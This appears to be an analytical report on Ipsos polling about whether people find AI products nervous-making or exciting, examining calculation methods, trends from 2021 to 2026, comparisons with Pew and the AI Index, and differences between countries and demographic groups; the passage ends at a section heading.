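# How many people say AI products make them nervous: the Ipsos figures by country and year

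## The question and how the percentage is calculated

Since late 2021, the polling firm Ipsos has asked adults in about 30 countries whether products and services that use artificial intelligence make them nervous. For the latest round, Ipsos interviewed people in 32 countries in March and April 2026. An average of 50% agreed that these products and services make them nervous, and an average of 51% agreed that they make them excited. The two figures add up to more than 100% because Ipsos presents the statements separately, so a person can agree with both. Ipsos' *The British reserve*, an article on the British results, correctly describes the 50% as a "32-country average". This is different from the share of people in the world, or even of the people interviewed, who are nervous.

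Ipsos, a market research company, runs this survey on Global Advisor, its online platform for polling many countries at once. It ran the first round for the World Economic Forum, interviewing 19,504 adults under 75 in 28 countries between 19 November and 3 December 2021 (World Economic Forum, *Emerging Economies More Optimistic about Artificial Intelligence, Survey Finds*, 2022). Ipsos skipped 2022 and has repeated the survey every year since, under the name AI Monitor from 2024. This report calls each round a "wave" and names it by the year of the interviews. Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) also charts the figures, with some changes, in the AI Index, its yearly report on the state of AI.

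### The wording

Ipsos asks respondents "How much do you agree or disagree with the following?" and shows them a list of statements, including "Products and services using artificial intelligence make me nervous." The nervous share is the percentage who agree with that statement. The excited share is the percentage who agree with an otherwise identical statement that ends in "excited."

The statement is about products and services, so someone who dreads AI's effect on the job market but is at ease with the AI in a phone's camera has no obvious answer. Ipsos lets each respondent decide which products count, but in 2021 only 50% on average said they knew which types of products and services use AI.

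In the first wave, in 2021, Ipsos opened the question by defining AI as "computers and robots doing things that traditionally require using human intelligence". *Global Opinions and Expectations about Artificial Intelligence* (2022) prints this definition beside every chart of the agree-or-disagree items. *Global Views on A.I. 2023* (2023) and the reports on the next two waves, Ipsos (2024) and Ipsos (2025), do not print it beside any of these charts. Ipsos may have dropped it from the questionnaire or only from the slides. The published reports do not show which, so we cannot assume that respondents in 2021 and in later years read the same introduction.

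The definition could affect how people answer. In late 2025, the polling firm Gallup tested a very similar one, about computers or other devices doing things that usually require human thinking, in 48 trial interviews in Colombia, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom. *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI* (Lau and Nugroho) reports that the definition confused people more than it helped. When asked what AI meant to them before hearing a definition, participants mostly talked about chatbots, and some South Africans called all AI ChatGPT. ChatGPT did not exist during the first wave in November 2021. Even with identical wording, many people in that wave probably thought of robots and recommendation systems, while many people later on probably thought of a chatbot. The 48 interviews cannot show how much this changes the percentage.

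Ipsos added the statement that AI products "make me excited" in 2023, so it has no 2021 figure for excitement and lists the change since 2021 as not available. The first wave, in 2021, had eight statements. "Make me nervous" was the only unfavourable one, and the closest to excitement was that AI products make life easier (60% agreed). The survey therefore provides no evidence on whether excitement has risen or fallen since before ChatGPT.

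| Wave | Interviews | Countries | Adults interviewed | Definition printed with the question | "Excited" statement | Label in the AI Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 19 Nov – 3 Dec 2021 | 28 | 19,504 | Yes | No | 2022 |
| 2023 | 26 May – 9 June 2023 | 31 | 22,816 | No | Yes | 2023 |
| 2024 | 19 April – 3 May 2024 | 32 | 23,685 | No | Yes | 2024 |
| 2025 | 21 March – 4 April 2025 | 30 | 23,216 | No | Yes | 2025 |

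### From one answer to a country average

Respondents choose from a scale with at least two grades of agreement. Ipsos heads its 2023 charts "% Agree (very/somewhat)", which shows that it combines the two before publishing. Someone who is slightly uneasy about AI products therefore counts as much as someone who is very afraid of them. Ipsos sometimes publishes the stronger grade separately. *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands* (Carmichael, 2025), a summary of the 2025 wave, reports that 79% want companies to disclose their use of AI and that 40% agree strongly. For nervousness, the reports on the first four waves give only the combined figure, so mild unease in a country could grow into real fear without changing the published percentage.

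People who take neither side are included in the calculation, which lowers the nervous share. In the 2024 charts, Ipsos shows 50% agreeing that AI products make them nervous, 41% disagreeing and the remaining 9% in between, presumably people who answered "don't know". The effect is small in most countries, but in Japan 25% agreed, 54% disagreed and 21% were in between. Leaving out that last group would raise Japan's nervous share from 25% to 32%. In India, where 18% were in between, leaving them out would raise it from 51% to 62%.

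Next comes weighting. Ipsos adjusts each national sample so that its make-up matches the adult population in the latest census. If a census puts women over 60 at a tenth of a country's adults and they are only a twentieth of the people interviewed, each of their answers counts double. The national figure is then:

nervous share = 100 × (total weight of the respondents who agree) ÷ (total weight of all respondents)

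Weighting can fix the balance between groups that are in the sample. It cannot bring in people who never join an online panel.

The last step turns the national percentages into one number. Ipsos adds them up and divides by the number of countries:

country average = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₖ) ÷ k

where p₁ to pₖ are the nervous shares of the k countries in that wave. Population plays no part. In 2024 the nervous share was 34% in China and 67% in Ireland. The plain mean of the pair is 50.5%. China has about 1.4 billion people and Ireland a little over 5 million, so if each person counted equally the answer would be 34.1%, which is China's own figure with a rounding error's worth of Ireland. In the full list of 32 countries, whose mean is 50.4%, taking out China would raise the average by half a point. Taking out Ireland would lower it by the same half point.

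Ipsos notes in its reports that the average takes no account of population size and "is not intended to suggest a total result". Weighting countries equally keeps two or three very populous countries from dominating the average, which suits a reader who wants to know what is typical of a country. But it also makes the average depend on which countries are surveyed, and that list has changed with every wave so far. Adding one country where very few people say they are nervous lowers the average even if no one has changed their mind.

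The average gives each country equal weight, so it is not the share of all the people interviewed who said AI products make them nervous. In 2024 Ipsos interviewed about 2,200 people in India, about 1,000 in each of twelve other countries and about 500 in each of the remaining nineteen. India supplied 9% of the interviews but counts for 3% of the average. Weighting the countries by these sample sizes would give 50.6%, which is almost the same as the average for this item in 2024.

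### The uncertainty around a national figure

Ipsos gives its online polls a "credibility interval" of plus or minus 3.5 percentage points for a sample of 1,000 and 5 points for a sample of 500. (Its report on the 2021 wave gives 4.8 points for the smaller sample.) An Irish figure of 67% from 500 people therefore has an interval of 62% to 72%.

The numbers come from a short calculation. A technical note by Ipsos sets out a 95% interval for the worst case, the result at which chance has the most room, which is 50%. It then widens the interval with a "design effect" of 1.3, because weighting makes some answers count for more than others and so leaves the sample with less information than its size suggests. In percentage points, this formula reproduces the published values:

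half-width ≈ 100 × 1.96 × √(1.3 × 0.25 ÷ n)

It gives 3.5 for n = 1,000 and 5.0 for n = 500. Most countries' nervous shares are near 50%, so the usual values are close to this worst case.

The change between two waves has a wider margin of error than a single figure, because both figures carry an error. The margin is about 7 points either way for two samples of 500, and about 5 for two samples of 1,000. Ireland's nervous share fell from 67% in 2024 to 64% in 2025, a change that chance alone could easily produce with samples of that size. The average over all countries varies much less by chance, because the errors in 32 separate samples largely cancel out. If those errors are independent, the margin for the 2024 average is about 0.8 points either way for that particular set of countries.

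Ipsos reports a credibility interval instead of the ordinary margin of error, which depends on random sampling. In a random sample, every member of the population has a known chance of selection, and an online panel of volunteers does not meet that condition. Ipsos therefore uses Bayesian statistics, which start from a prior assumption about the answer (here, that every percentage is equally likely) and update it with the data. When pollsters began to publish such intervals, the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR) thought the practice new enough to need a public explanation. Its *Understanding a credibility interval* refers to its earlier caution about the scientific quality of opt-in online polls. In its reply, *Our Brave New World*, Ipsos agrees that a margin of error cannot be used for online polls and calls the Bayesian approach an experiment, one way forward among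 others.

The interval doesn't account for how well the sample represents the country, and this matters more for interpreting the nervous share than the dispute over the interval's name. As the formula shows, the interval depends on sample size and a fixed allowance for weighting. It would be 5 points for either 500 people picked at random from all of Peru or 500 well-connected residents of Lima.

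### What the AI Index changes

Stanford HAI takes its numbers from Ipsos, but anyone who sets the two side by side will find that they do not always match.

Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024) labels the first wave "2022", the year it was published, and describes the rise in nervousness up to mid-2023 as a change "over the last year", although the interviews were 18 months apart. Ipsos also calls its January 2022 report the "2022" monitor. The label is misleading because it suggests that the interviews took place in the year ChatGPT came out, when Ipsos had finished them almost a year before the November 2022 launch.

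Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) still labels the axis of its main chart "% of respondents", but for the reasons above, the figures are averages of national percentages.

For 2025, Ipsos published a nervous share of 53%, while Stanford HAI gives 52%. Stanford HAI probably included China in its average, since a footnote says Ipsos supplied it with Chinese data for 2025 that may not appear in Ipsos's own reports. The 30 national figures that Ipsos published, which exclude China, average 52.5%, so a slight decrease would make the average round to 52% instead of 53%. Stanford HAI puts China's nervous share below 50%, which is low enough to cause that decrease. If China's share were still 34%, as in 2024, the average would be 51.9%. Stanford HAI does not explain this explicitly, and its text still describes a survey of 30 countries and 23,216 adults, which is the count without China.

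The same chapter gives the rise in nervousness since 2024 as 2 percentage points, to 52%, and two pages later as 3 points. Ipsos' own published averages rose 3 points, from 50% to 53%, so the larger figure may be left over from the 30-country version.

Including China cannot explain all the differences between the Stanford HAI and Ipsos figures. Stanford HAI also reports that 59% of respondents in 2025 saw more benefits than drawbacks in AI products, while Ipsos published 56%. Even if everyone interviewed in China had agreed with that statement, adding the country would have raised the average only to 57%, so there must be another difference in the calculation or an error. The gap on nervousness is only one point and has a plausible cause, but Ipsos' own reports are the safer source for a figure to quote.

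## How the average moved from 2021 to 2026

The nervous share averaged 39% in 2021 and 52% in 2023, and has stayed between 50% and 53% since. The excited share has fallen by one point a wave, from 54% in 2023 to 51% in 2026. Ipsos surveys a slightly different list of countries each time, so the table also gives averages for the 24 repeat countries, which have taken part in every wave and which Ipsos uses to compare 2021 with 2023.

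| Wave | Interviews | Countries | Nervous, published | Nervous, 24 repeat countries | Excited, published | Excited, 24 repeat countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 19 Nov – 3 Dec 2021 | 28 | 39% | 39.0% | – | – |
| 2023 | 26 May – 9 June 2023 | 31 | 52% | 50.7% | 54% | 51.8% |
| 2024 | 19 April – 3 May 2024 | 32 | 50% | 49.5% | 53% | 50.0% |
| 2025 | 21 March – 4 April 2025 | 30 | 53% | 51.5% | 52% | 49.5% |
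| 2026 | March – April 2026 | 32 | 50% | 49.6% | 51% | 47.4% |

The repeat-country figures are this report's own simple averages of the national percentages in Ipsos' tables. Ipsos rounds those percentages to whole numbers, which could shift each average by about a tenth of a point. India was in both the 2021 and 2023 waves, but Ipsos does not count it among the 24, probably because it has moved most of its Indian interviews from online to face to face.

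### The jump between 2021 and 2023

The published average rose by 13 points. In the countries surveyed both times, it rose by 11.6 points, or 12 after rounding, so about one point of the published rise came from the change in which countries were surveyed. China and Russia, which had some of the lowest shares of nervous people in 2021 (30% and 28%), were not in the 2023 wave. Ireland and New Zealand joined in 2023, at 62% and 63%.

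The share of people who say AI products make them nervous rose in all 24 countries surveyed in both years. The largest increase was in Italy, from 26% to 50%, followed by France, from 32% to 52%, and Australia and Chile, by 18 points each. Chance could explain the increases in South Africa (from 52% to 53%), Spain and Japan (three points each), and Colombia and Türkiye (six points each), but it cannot explain the overall pattern. If nothing had really changed and each country's share were equally likely to go up or down, the probability of 24 rises would be about one in 17 million.

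Agreement with the other statements in the survey changed much less. Ipsos' *AI is making the world more nervous* reports that nervousness rose more than any other AI measure in those 18 months, while the share who said they knew which products use AI hardly changed. In the repeat countries, the share who said that AI products have more benefits than drawbacks also rose slightly, from 49.2% to 52.4%.

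That second result is also some evidence that nervousness didn't rise only because people in 2023 were readier to agree with any statement Ipsos gave them. If that were the reason, agreement that AI has more benefits than drawbacks should have risen about as much as nervousness did, but it rose by 3 points while nervousness rose by 12.

### The smaller moves since 2023

To judge changes of two or three points, we need the sampling error of the average. Assuming, as before, that the national errors are independent, the formula is:

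margin of the average = √(m₁² + m₂² + … + mₖ²) ÷ k

where m₁ to mₖ are the margins of the k national figures. In 2024 Ipsos interviewed about 1,000 people in ten of the repeat countries (a margin of 3.5 points) and about 500 in the other fourteen (5 points). The margin of their average is therefore √(10 × 3.5² + 14 × 5²) ÷ 24, or about 0.9 points either way. Without Ipsos' allowance for weighting, the 0.8 points for the full list would be 0.7. For a change between two waves, the margin is about 1.3 points in the repeat countries and 1.1 in the full list.

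The published average fell from 52% in 2023 to 50% in 2024, but much of that fall came from rounding and from a change in the list of countries. Without China, which was not in the 2023 survey, the 2024 average would have been 51%. In the countries surveyed in both years, the average fell by 1.1 points, which chance could explain. Ipsos called the published fall "well within the margins". That would be right for a single country, but a fall of two full points in the average, before rounding, would be larger than chance usually produces.

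Ipsos introduced its 2024 results by asking whether people were getting used to AI and their nervousness had peaked, or whether nervousness had only plateaued and might rise again as AI tools spread into work, school and entertainment.

In the next wave, the average rose from 50.4% to 52.5%, published as a rise from 50% to 53%, which seemed to support the second answer. The rise in the repeat countries was 2.0 points, more than sampling error would normally produce, but it was much less widespread than the shift from 2021 to 2023. The figure rose in 15 of the 24 countries, fell in seven and did not change in two. More than half of the net increase came from Hungary, Chile and Colombia, where Ipsos interviews only about 500 people per country.

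In 2026 the average for the repeat countries fell by about two points, to 49.6%. That is 1.1 points below the 2023 figure, again a difference that chance could explain. So there has been no lasting decline and no second climb. The rise in 2025 and the fall in 2026 are each a little too large for sampling error alone, if the 2026 samples were about as big as the earlier ones. But a poll can also move by two points because of who is on the panels that spring or what has been in the news that month.

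### Excitement has fallen more than the published figures show

The published share of people excited about AI products fell by three points between 2023 and 2026. In the repeat countries it fell by 4.4 points, from 51.8% to 47.4%, well outside the margin of 1.3. Excitement has fallen in every wave since Ipsos began measuring it. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) says that attitudes have not shifted much since the jump between the first two waves, which is a fair description of nervousness but not of excitement.

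The published average obscures part of this because it includes countries outside the 24. China is the clearest example. Ipsos first asked a Chinese sample about excitement in 2024, and 80% said that AI products made them excited, the highest figure of any country. China alone raised the average from 51.7% to 52.6%, so Ipsos published 53% instead of 52%.

China and New Zealand dropped out of Ipsos' published results in 2025. This didn't change the average for nervousness, because their 2024 figures (34% and 66%) averaged 50%, the same as the overall figure. Their 2024 excitement figures were 80% and 43%, so removing them lowered that average by about half a point. The published share of people who were excited fell from 53% to 52%, but the fall came entirely from the change in countries and rounding. In the 30 countries included in both years, the share was 52.0% in 2024 and 52.1% in 2025.

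In 2026, excitement averaged 51% across all 32 countries and 47.4% across the 24 repeat countries, so the other eight must have averaged about 62%. The countries outside the 24 averaged about the same in 2023, when there were seven of them. Excitement therefore fell in the repeat countries but stayed high in the others.

The choice of countries affects which feeling appears more common. In the published figures for 2026, excitement is just ahead of nervousness, 51% to 50%. In the repeat countries, nervousness is ahead, 49.6% to 47.4%, and has been since 2025. Neither version is wrong, but the claim that the world is slightly more excited than nervous depends on eight countries.

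### Did ChatGPT cause the jump?

Ipsos and Stanford HAI both connect the rise in nervousness with ChatGPT. Stanford HAI presents the 2023 figures as a shift in public feeling after ChatGPT's release, and Ipsos calls its introduction an "earthquake". The Ipsos data cannot establish that connection. Ipsos took no reading in the 18 months between the first two waves, and ChatGPT came out about two-thirds of the way through that gap, on 30 November 2022. Going by these figures alone, the whole increase could have happened before ChatGPT was released.

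*Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025) compares two representative surveys of the Swiss population, each of about 1,500 people, from January–February 2022 and July–August 2023. Acceptance of AI fell significantly in four of the seven decision-making situations described to respondents, and demand for human oversight grew. The study is a useful second measurement, made with quite different questions in a country that Ipsos did not survey in either of its first two waves. But it has the same gap between surveys as the Ipsos data, so it doesn't help to date the change.

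Better data exist for the United States, where Pew Research Center (2026) has asked Americans every year since 2021 whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both.

| Pew survey dates | More concerned than excited | Equally concerned and excited | More excited than concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 November 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
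| 12–18 December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| 31 July – 6 August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| 12–18 August 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| 9–15 June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| 22–28 June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

Pew's concerned share barely moved in the year before ChatGPT's release. It then rose by 14 points between December 2022 and August 2023, and has stayed within two points of its August 2023 level since. As far as its survey dates can show, Ipsos' nervous share for the United States followed the same pattern, rising from 52% in 2021 to 63% in 2023 and then 64% in both 2024 and 2025. The two surveys' levels are not comparable, because Pew asks people to weigh concern against excitement and Ipsos does not. But the timing of the rise in Pew's series makes it unlikely that most of the American increase came before ChatGPT.

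Pew's figures also weaken two other explanations for the jump. Ipsos may have stopped showing respondents a definition of AI after 2021, and its online panels are not random samples. Pew found a jump of similar size between December 2022 and August 2023, even though it asked the same question both times and recruits its panel by randomly sampling home addresses. In 2021, Pew had introduced the question with a sentence about computer programs that learn human tasks. The result went from 37% then to 38% in December 2022, after Pew had dropped the sentence, so the sentence probably made little difference, at least in the United States.

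The timing cannot show which part of those eight months mattered. Pew began its December survey 12 days after the release and found almost no change from the year before, so the release did not alarm Americans immediately. GPT-4, a much more capable model, came out the following spring, as did a widely reported open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful systems. People could have become nervous after using a chatbot, reading about one, or hearing well-known researchers say they were frightened, and a poll taken in August would not show which.

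Some evidence suggests that news coverage played a role. *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes an analysis of newspaper headlines before and after ChatGPT's launch, which found that coverage of AI grew and became more negative. People also posted about AI more often on Twitter, but *Public Perception of Generative AI on Twitter* (2023) found that they generally viewed generative AI positively. More attention to AI therefore doesn't necessarily mean more fear, and the tone of what people read may have mattered as much as the product itself. If so, ChatGPT could still be the cause indirectly, since there would have been much less to write about without it.

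Pew Research Center's *Growing public concern about the role of artificial intelligence in daily life* allows a rough check on whether hearing more about AI made people more worried. Between December 2022 and August 2023, the share of Americans who had heard a lot about AI rose by 7 points, to 33%. That increase cannot by itself explain the jump in concern, because in December the people who had heard a lot were less likely to be mostly concerned than those who had heard a little (31% against 39%). Concern then rose by 16 points among those who had heard a lot and by 19 points among those who had heard a little. If close attention to AI made people worried, we would expect the larger rise in the first group. The test is imperfect, since many people must have moved from one group to the other in those months, but it suggests that worry spread well beyond the people who were following the subject.

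ChatGPT's release also does little to explain recent changes. Pew's total has been steady since 2023, but opinion has shifted within age groups. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI, concerned* shows that the mostly concerned share of adults under 30 rose from 42% in 2023 to 55% in 2026, while the share among people aged 50 to 64 fell from 59% to 47%. These changes nearly cancel out in the total. The worry among younger adults may have more to do with work than with chatbots, since 73% of them now expect AI to lead to fewer jobs in the United States over the next 20 years, up from 61% in 2024.

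## Why Asian and English-speaking countries differ

In the 2026 wave, the share of respondents who said AI products made them excited averaged 71% in eight Asian countries and 34.5% in the six English-speaking ones, a gap of 36.5 points. The share who said AI products made them nervous averaged 48.6% in the Asian countries and 64.7% in the English-speaking ones, a gap of only 16 points.

| Country | Nervous, 2026 | Excited, 2026 | Agreed with both, at least |
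|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | 67% | 26% | 0% |
| Australia | 67% | 36% | 3% |
| New Zealand | 65% | 40% | 5% |
| United States | 64% | 33% | 0% |
| Ireland | 63% | 43% | 6% |
| Great Britain | 62% | 29% | 0% |
| India | 63% | 79% | 42% |
| Thailand | 61% | 77% | 38% |
| Singapore | 58% | 61% | 19% |
| Malaysia | 53% | 71% | 24% |
| Indonesia | 43% | 76% | 19% |
| China | 40% | 83% | 23% |
| South Korea | 40% | 74% | 14% |
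| Japan | 31% | 47% | 0% |

People are more excited in every Asian country than in any English-speaking one, although excitement in Japan, the lowest of the Asian countries, is only slightly above that in Ireland, the highest of the English-speaking ones. The groups overlap on nervousness, with Indians and Thais about as nervous as Britons. There is no typical Asian level of nervousness, since it ranges from 31% to 63% across the Asian countries, while the English-speaking countries are all within five points of each other.

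### Many people feel both

The last column of the table gives the minimum share of people who agreed with both statements. In India, 63% agreed that AI products make them nervous and 79% that AI products make them excited. Those shares add up to 142%, so at least 42% must have agreed with both. Ipsos also reports that the same people often feel both emotions. In Japan, the two shares add up to only 78%, so at least 22% agreed with neither.

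A country's nervousness is also a poor predictor of its excitement. A correlation of −1 would mean that excitement falls in a straight line as nervousness rises, and 0 would mean no linear relationship. The correlation was −0.14 across the 30 countries in the 2025 wave and about −0.16 in 2026. The weak negative correlation in 2025 comes from the English-speaking countries, and without them it is +0.19. With so few countries, chance could easily produce any of these values.

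India is one of the most nervous countries in the Ipsos data, but according to the website Economics Observatory, it is near the optimistic end of Pew's 2025 results. Pew asks people to weigh concern against excitement, so both results can be true if many Indians are nervous and even more are excited.

### Where other regions fit

Ipsos' national results for 2025, which leave out China and New Zealand, allow a comparison with continental Europe and Latin America.

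| Region | Countries | Nervous, 2025 | Excited, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English-speaking | 5 | 64.0% | 37.4% |
| Continental Europe | 10 | 49.3% | 42.1% |
| Latin America | 6 | 51.5% | 57.3% |
| Asia | 7 | 49.7% | 69.0% |

Nervousness was close to 50% everywhere except in the English-speaking countries, where it was higher. Excitement varied much more, and continental Europe was closer to the English-speaking countries than to Asia. An explanation therefore has to cover both why people in English-speaking countries are more nervous than everyone else and why Asians and Latin Americans are more excited than Europeans and Americans.

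The 2026 results look similar. In the 17 repeat countries that are neither Asian nor English-speaking (nine in continental Europe, six in Latin America, plus South Africa and Türkiye), the averages were about 47% nervous and 48% excited. In 2025, at least, people in continental Europe were not more likely to be nervous, although Ipsos' summary of the 2026 wave describes people in Europe and North America that way.

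Some continental Europeans may not have made up their minds. Social Europe's *Europeans are more pragmatic about AI than their prophets* describes a survey in which 45% of Hungarians and Italians, 44% of the French and 41% of Germans were neutral about AI's merits or answered "don't know".

Ipsos's 2025 survey did not include Israel. In Pew's survey that year, Israel and South Korea were the only countries where people were not more concerned than excited about AI, so Israelis' views are probably closer to South Koreans' than to Americans'.

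Other polls show a similar divide. In a June 2026 poll covered by GZERO Media (2026), Americans and Canadians were the most negative about whether AI would make society better, followed by the French, British and Germans. Nigerians were the most positive, followed by people in Vietnam, India and Brazil. In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, Roser (2026) compared five surveys and found more negative than positive views in all of them, so the American result doesn't depend on one pollster's wording.

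### Age, sex and income

In 2023, Ipsos published both shares for different groups of people, averaged across the 31 countries.

| Group, 2023 | Nervous | Excited |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 51% | 58% |
| Women | 53% | 50% |
| Generation Z | 51% | 64% |
| Millennials | 52% | 60% |
| Generation X | 52% | 51% |
| Baby boomers | 52% | 38% |
| Lower income | 53% | 50% |
| Middle income | 53% | 52% |
| Upper income | 51% | 61% |
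| Lower education | 51% | 47% |
| Medium education | 51% | 53% |
| Higher education | 54% | 59% |

In every group, between 51% and 54% of people said AI products made them nervous, while the share by country ranged from 23% in Japan to 69% in Australia. Excitement varied by both group and country, with a 26-point gap between the youngest and oldest generations. By 2026 the age pattern in nervousness had changed a little, and adults under 35 were both the most nervous and the most excited.

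Pew Research Center's 2025 polling seems to contradict this, but the two pollsters could both be right. In most of the countries Pew polled, people aged 50 and over were more likely than those under 35 to be mainly concerned about AI. In Greece, the figures were 59% and 18%. If old and young people are equally nervous but the young are much more excited, more of the old will say their concern outweighs their excitement. The same reasoning could explain why Pew found British women more concerned than British men (47% against 32%), while in the Ipsos averages the sexes differ by only two points on nervousness and eight on excitement.

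Country is a better guide to someone's nervousness than age, sex or income, but it is still a poor one. To see how poor, we can score each answer as 1 if the person agrees and 0 otherwise, and count every country equally. The share of all the variation in answers that lies between countries is then:

share between countries = variance of the national shares ÷ (p × (1 − p))

where p is the country average, written as a fraction. For 2025 this gives about 3% for nervousness and 8% for excitement. All the remaining variation is between people in the same country. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a study of support for military AI in nine countries, reports a similar figure of 4.8%. A gap of 36 points between groups of countries is large for a survey, but a quarter of Canadians are excited about AI products and four in ten Chinese respondents are nervous about them.

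### National income and expected gains

People in richer countries tend to be less enthusiastic about AI, though Singapore is an exception. Economics Observatory compared national income with answers to Ipsos' question on whether AI products have more benefits than drawbacks. In every country with GDP per person below $36,000, adjusted for local prices, people expected more benefits than drawbacks.

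Economics Observatory also describes a study of 14,000 workers in 31 countries, which found lower expectations of AI's economic impact in more developed countries. The study suggests possible reasons, though they are hard to test. People in poorer countries may see AI as a way to modernise industries and make up for missing skills. Richer countries have more of the service jobs that generative AI can automate, and their workers may know more about the risks of information technology.

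Income explains nervousness much less well than it explains excitement. India and Thailand are far poorer than Britain but have about the same share of nervous people, while Japan is rich and has the lowest nervous share in the table. In 2025 the nervous share was also 15 points higher in the English-speaking countries than in continental Europe, where several countries are similarly rich. Excitement doesn't always follow income either. South Korea is rich, yet 74% of people there are excited.

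*Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) reports that in Gallup's 2026 survey of 37 countries, people in wealthy countries with many daily AI users tended to fear more for the future, which Gallup called the "Paradox of the Worried West". Ipsos's results may differ because it asked about nervousness over AI products, and someone can expect AI to harm society without being nervous about the products they use. If heavy users worry more, inexperience with AI probably doesn't explain Western worry. Despite these fears, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that positive feelings were more common than negative ones in 34 of the 37 countries.

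Ipsos prefers a more direct economic explanation. In its report on the 2025 wave, it says the most excited countries tend to be those where people expect AI to help their economy, and calls this perhaps the most compelling reason for the differences. Ipsos' 2026 results for Britain and the United States fit this explanation. Only 18% of Britons expect AI to improve the national economy, and *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI* reports that Americans were the most likely of all 32 nationalities to think AI will make their economy worse.

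This explanation is close to circular, because people who like AI will probably expect it to help the economy, whatever made them like it. Ipsos asked both questions in the same survey, so the results cannot show which opinion came first.

Fear of losing one's own job does not explain the gap well either. Only 22% of British workers expect AI to replace them within five years, compared with an average of 35% across the 32 countries. In 2023, workers in Southeast Asia were the most likely to expect major disruption to their jobs, and those in Northern Europe were the least likely. Britons are much gloomier about the job market as a whole, with 56% expecting AI to make it worse.

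Ipsos has also suggested that AI looks like a threat in countries where people want to defend the status quo and an opportunity in countries where they want to change it. This might explain the excitement in India or Indonesia. It fits the United States less well, because Ipsos also attributes pessimism there to a widespread belief that the economy is "rigged for the rich and powerful", and people who believe that have little reason to defend the status quo.

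### Trust in government

In 2025 Ipsos asked people in 30 countries whether they trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly. Only 31% of Americans did, the lowest share of any country surveyed, and Ipsos suggests this could explain some of their nervousness.

However, the national figures don't support trust as a general explanation for nervousness. The correlation between the two is +0.04, or about −0.15 without Japan, an extreme case. Singapore had the highest trust, at 81%, but 58% of people there were nervous. In Japan, only 32% trusted the government on AI and only 29% were nervous. Ireland and the United States had the same share who were nervous (64%), even though trust was 18 points higher in Ireland.

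Trust is much more closely related to excitement, with a correlation of +0.71, but this does not show that trust makes people excited. People who like AI may be more inclined to believe that their government can handle it. In some countries, people may also be more likely to agree with any statement, which would raise both shares.

Ipsos also checked whether the age of the population explained the differences between countries, and found that it mostly did not.

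### Studies of individuals

The 30 national averages cannot show whether the people who trust their government are the same people who like AI. That requires data on individuals. *Conditional Values* (Flanders and Nungsari, 2026) analysed provisional data on 40,960 people in 24 countries from the World Values Survey, which includes a question on whether AI is good or bad for humanity. The paper used a statistical model trained to predict each person's answer from their answers to other questions.

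The best predictor by far of someone's view of AI was whether they thought science and technology make the world better. This was among the ten strongest predictors in every country in at least one run of the analysis. In some groups of people, confidence that institutions are competent and honest went with a favourable view of AI. But with the other factors held constant, having more confidence in the government than one's compatriots sometimes predicted an unfavourable view.

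Within most countries, optimism about science is a good predictor of people's views of AI, but it doesn't explain the differences between countries. Flanders and Nungsari sorted the 24 countries into three groups by their people's values, without using the answers about AI. The group with the least optimism about science (Bangladesh, Egypt, Indonesia and Morocco) had the most favourable view of AI, at 66% of those who gave an opinion. A more secular and liberal group, which includes the United States, Canada, Japan, Singapore and Thailand, was at 61%, and the remaining ten countries were at 57%. The secular group didn't come last, as it should have if attitudes simply became more negative as countries developed. The 66% may be somewhat inflated because it excludes people who had never heard of AI or gave no opinion, and Indonesia and Egypt had many of them.

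The factors that predict opinion in one country also predict it less well in another. The researchers trained the model on 23 countries and tested it on the one left out. Given one person with a favourable view and one with an unfavourable view, it identified which was which 65% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. When its training data included people from the countries it was tested on, it was right 77% of the time.

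*Beyond Killer Robots* found more similarity between countries. Differences in people's attitudes, such as optimism about AI and hawkishness, accounted for 48% of the variation between its nine countries. So the countries differed partly because these attitudes were more common in some than in others, rather than because people with the same attitudes thought differently in each place. This still leaves unexplained why optimism about AI is more common in some countries.

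### Language and media

None of the explanations so far accounts for the high nervousness in English-speaking countries. The most obvious thing these countries have in common is their language, so they also share a lot of news and online discussion. This could explain why such similar shares of their people say AI products make them nervous, even though trust in government differs between the countries.

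Some evidence suggests that Americans see mostly unfavourable coverage. Ipsos' *Why AI Makes Americans Nervous* reports that only 23% say the AI news they see is generally positive. It also reports that 39% expect AI to cause widespread job losses within a year, while only 21% expect benefits such as major medical breakthroughs that soon. But without the same figures for countries such as Germany or South Korea, we cannot tell whether American news is unusually negative or Americans are more inclined to see it that way.

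Many people in India, Singapore and South Africa also use English. People in India and Singapore are fairly nervous, which fits this explanation, but only 47% of South Africans said they were nervous in 2025. People in all three countries are far more excited about AI than those in the six English-speaking countries, so reading English-language news evidently does not turn people against AI altogether.

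The language of the questionnaire could matter too, since "nervous" may be a milder word in English than its translations are in other languages. French-speaking Canadians would be a useful test because they share a government and an economy with other Canadians, but many follow different media and would answer in French. If they were much less likely than English-speaking Canadians to say they were nervous, media or translation would be a more likely cause than national income or trust in government.

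## What wording and sampling do to the figure

How many people seem worried about AI depends heavily on the question. In early 2025, an average of 53% across 30 countries told Ipsos that AI products make them nervous. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), a study by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG, asked about a list of possible harms and found 79% at least moderately concerned. *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025), a Pew Research Center report on 25 countries, found that a median of 34% were more concerned than excited. The surveys took place within about six months of each other.

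### What "nervous" leaves open

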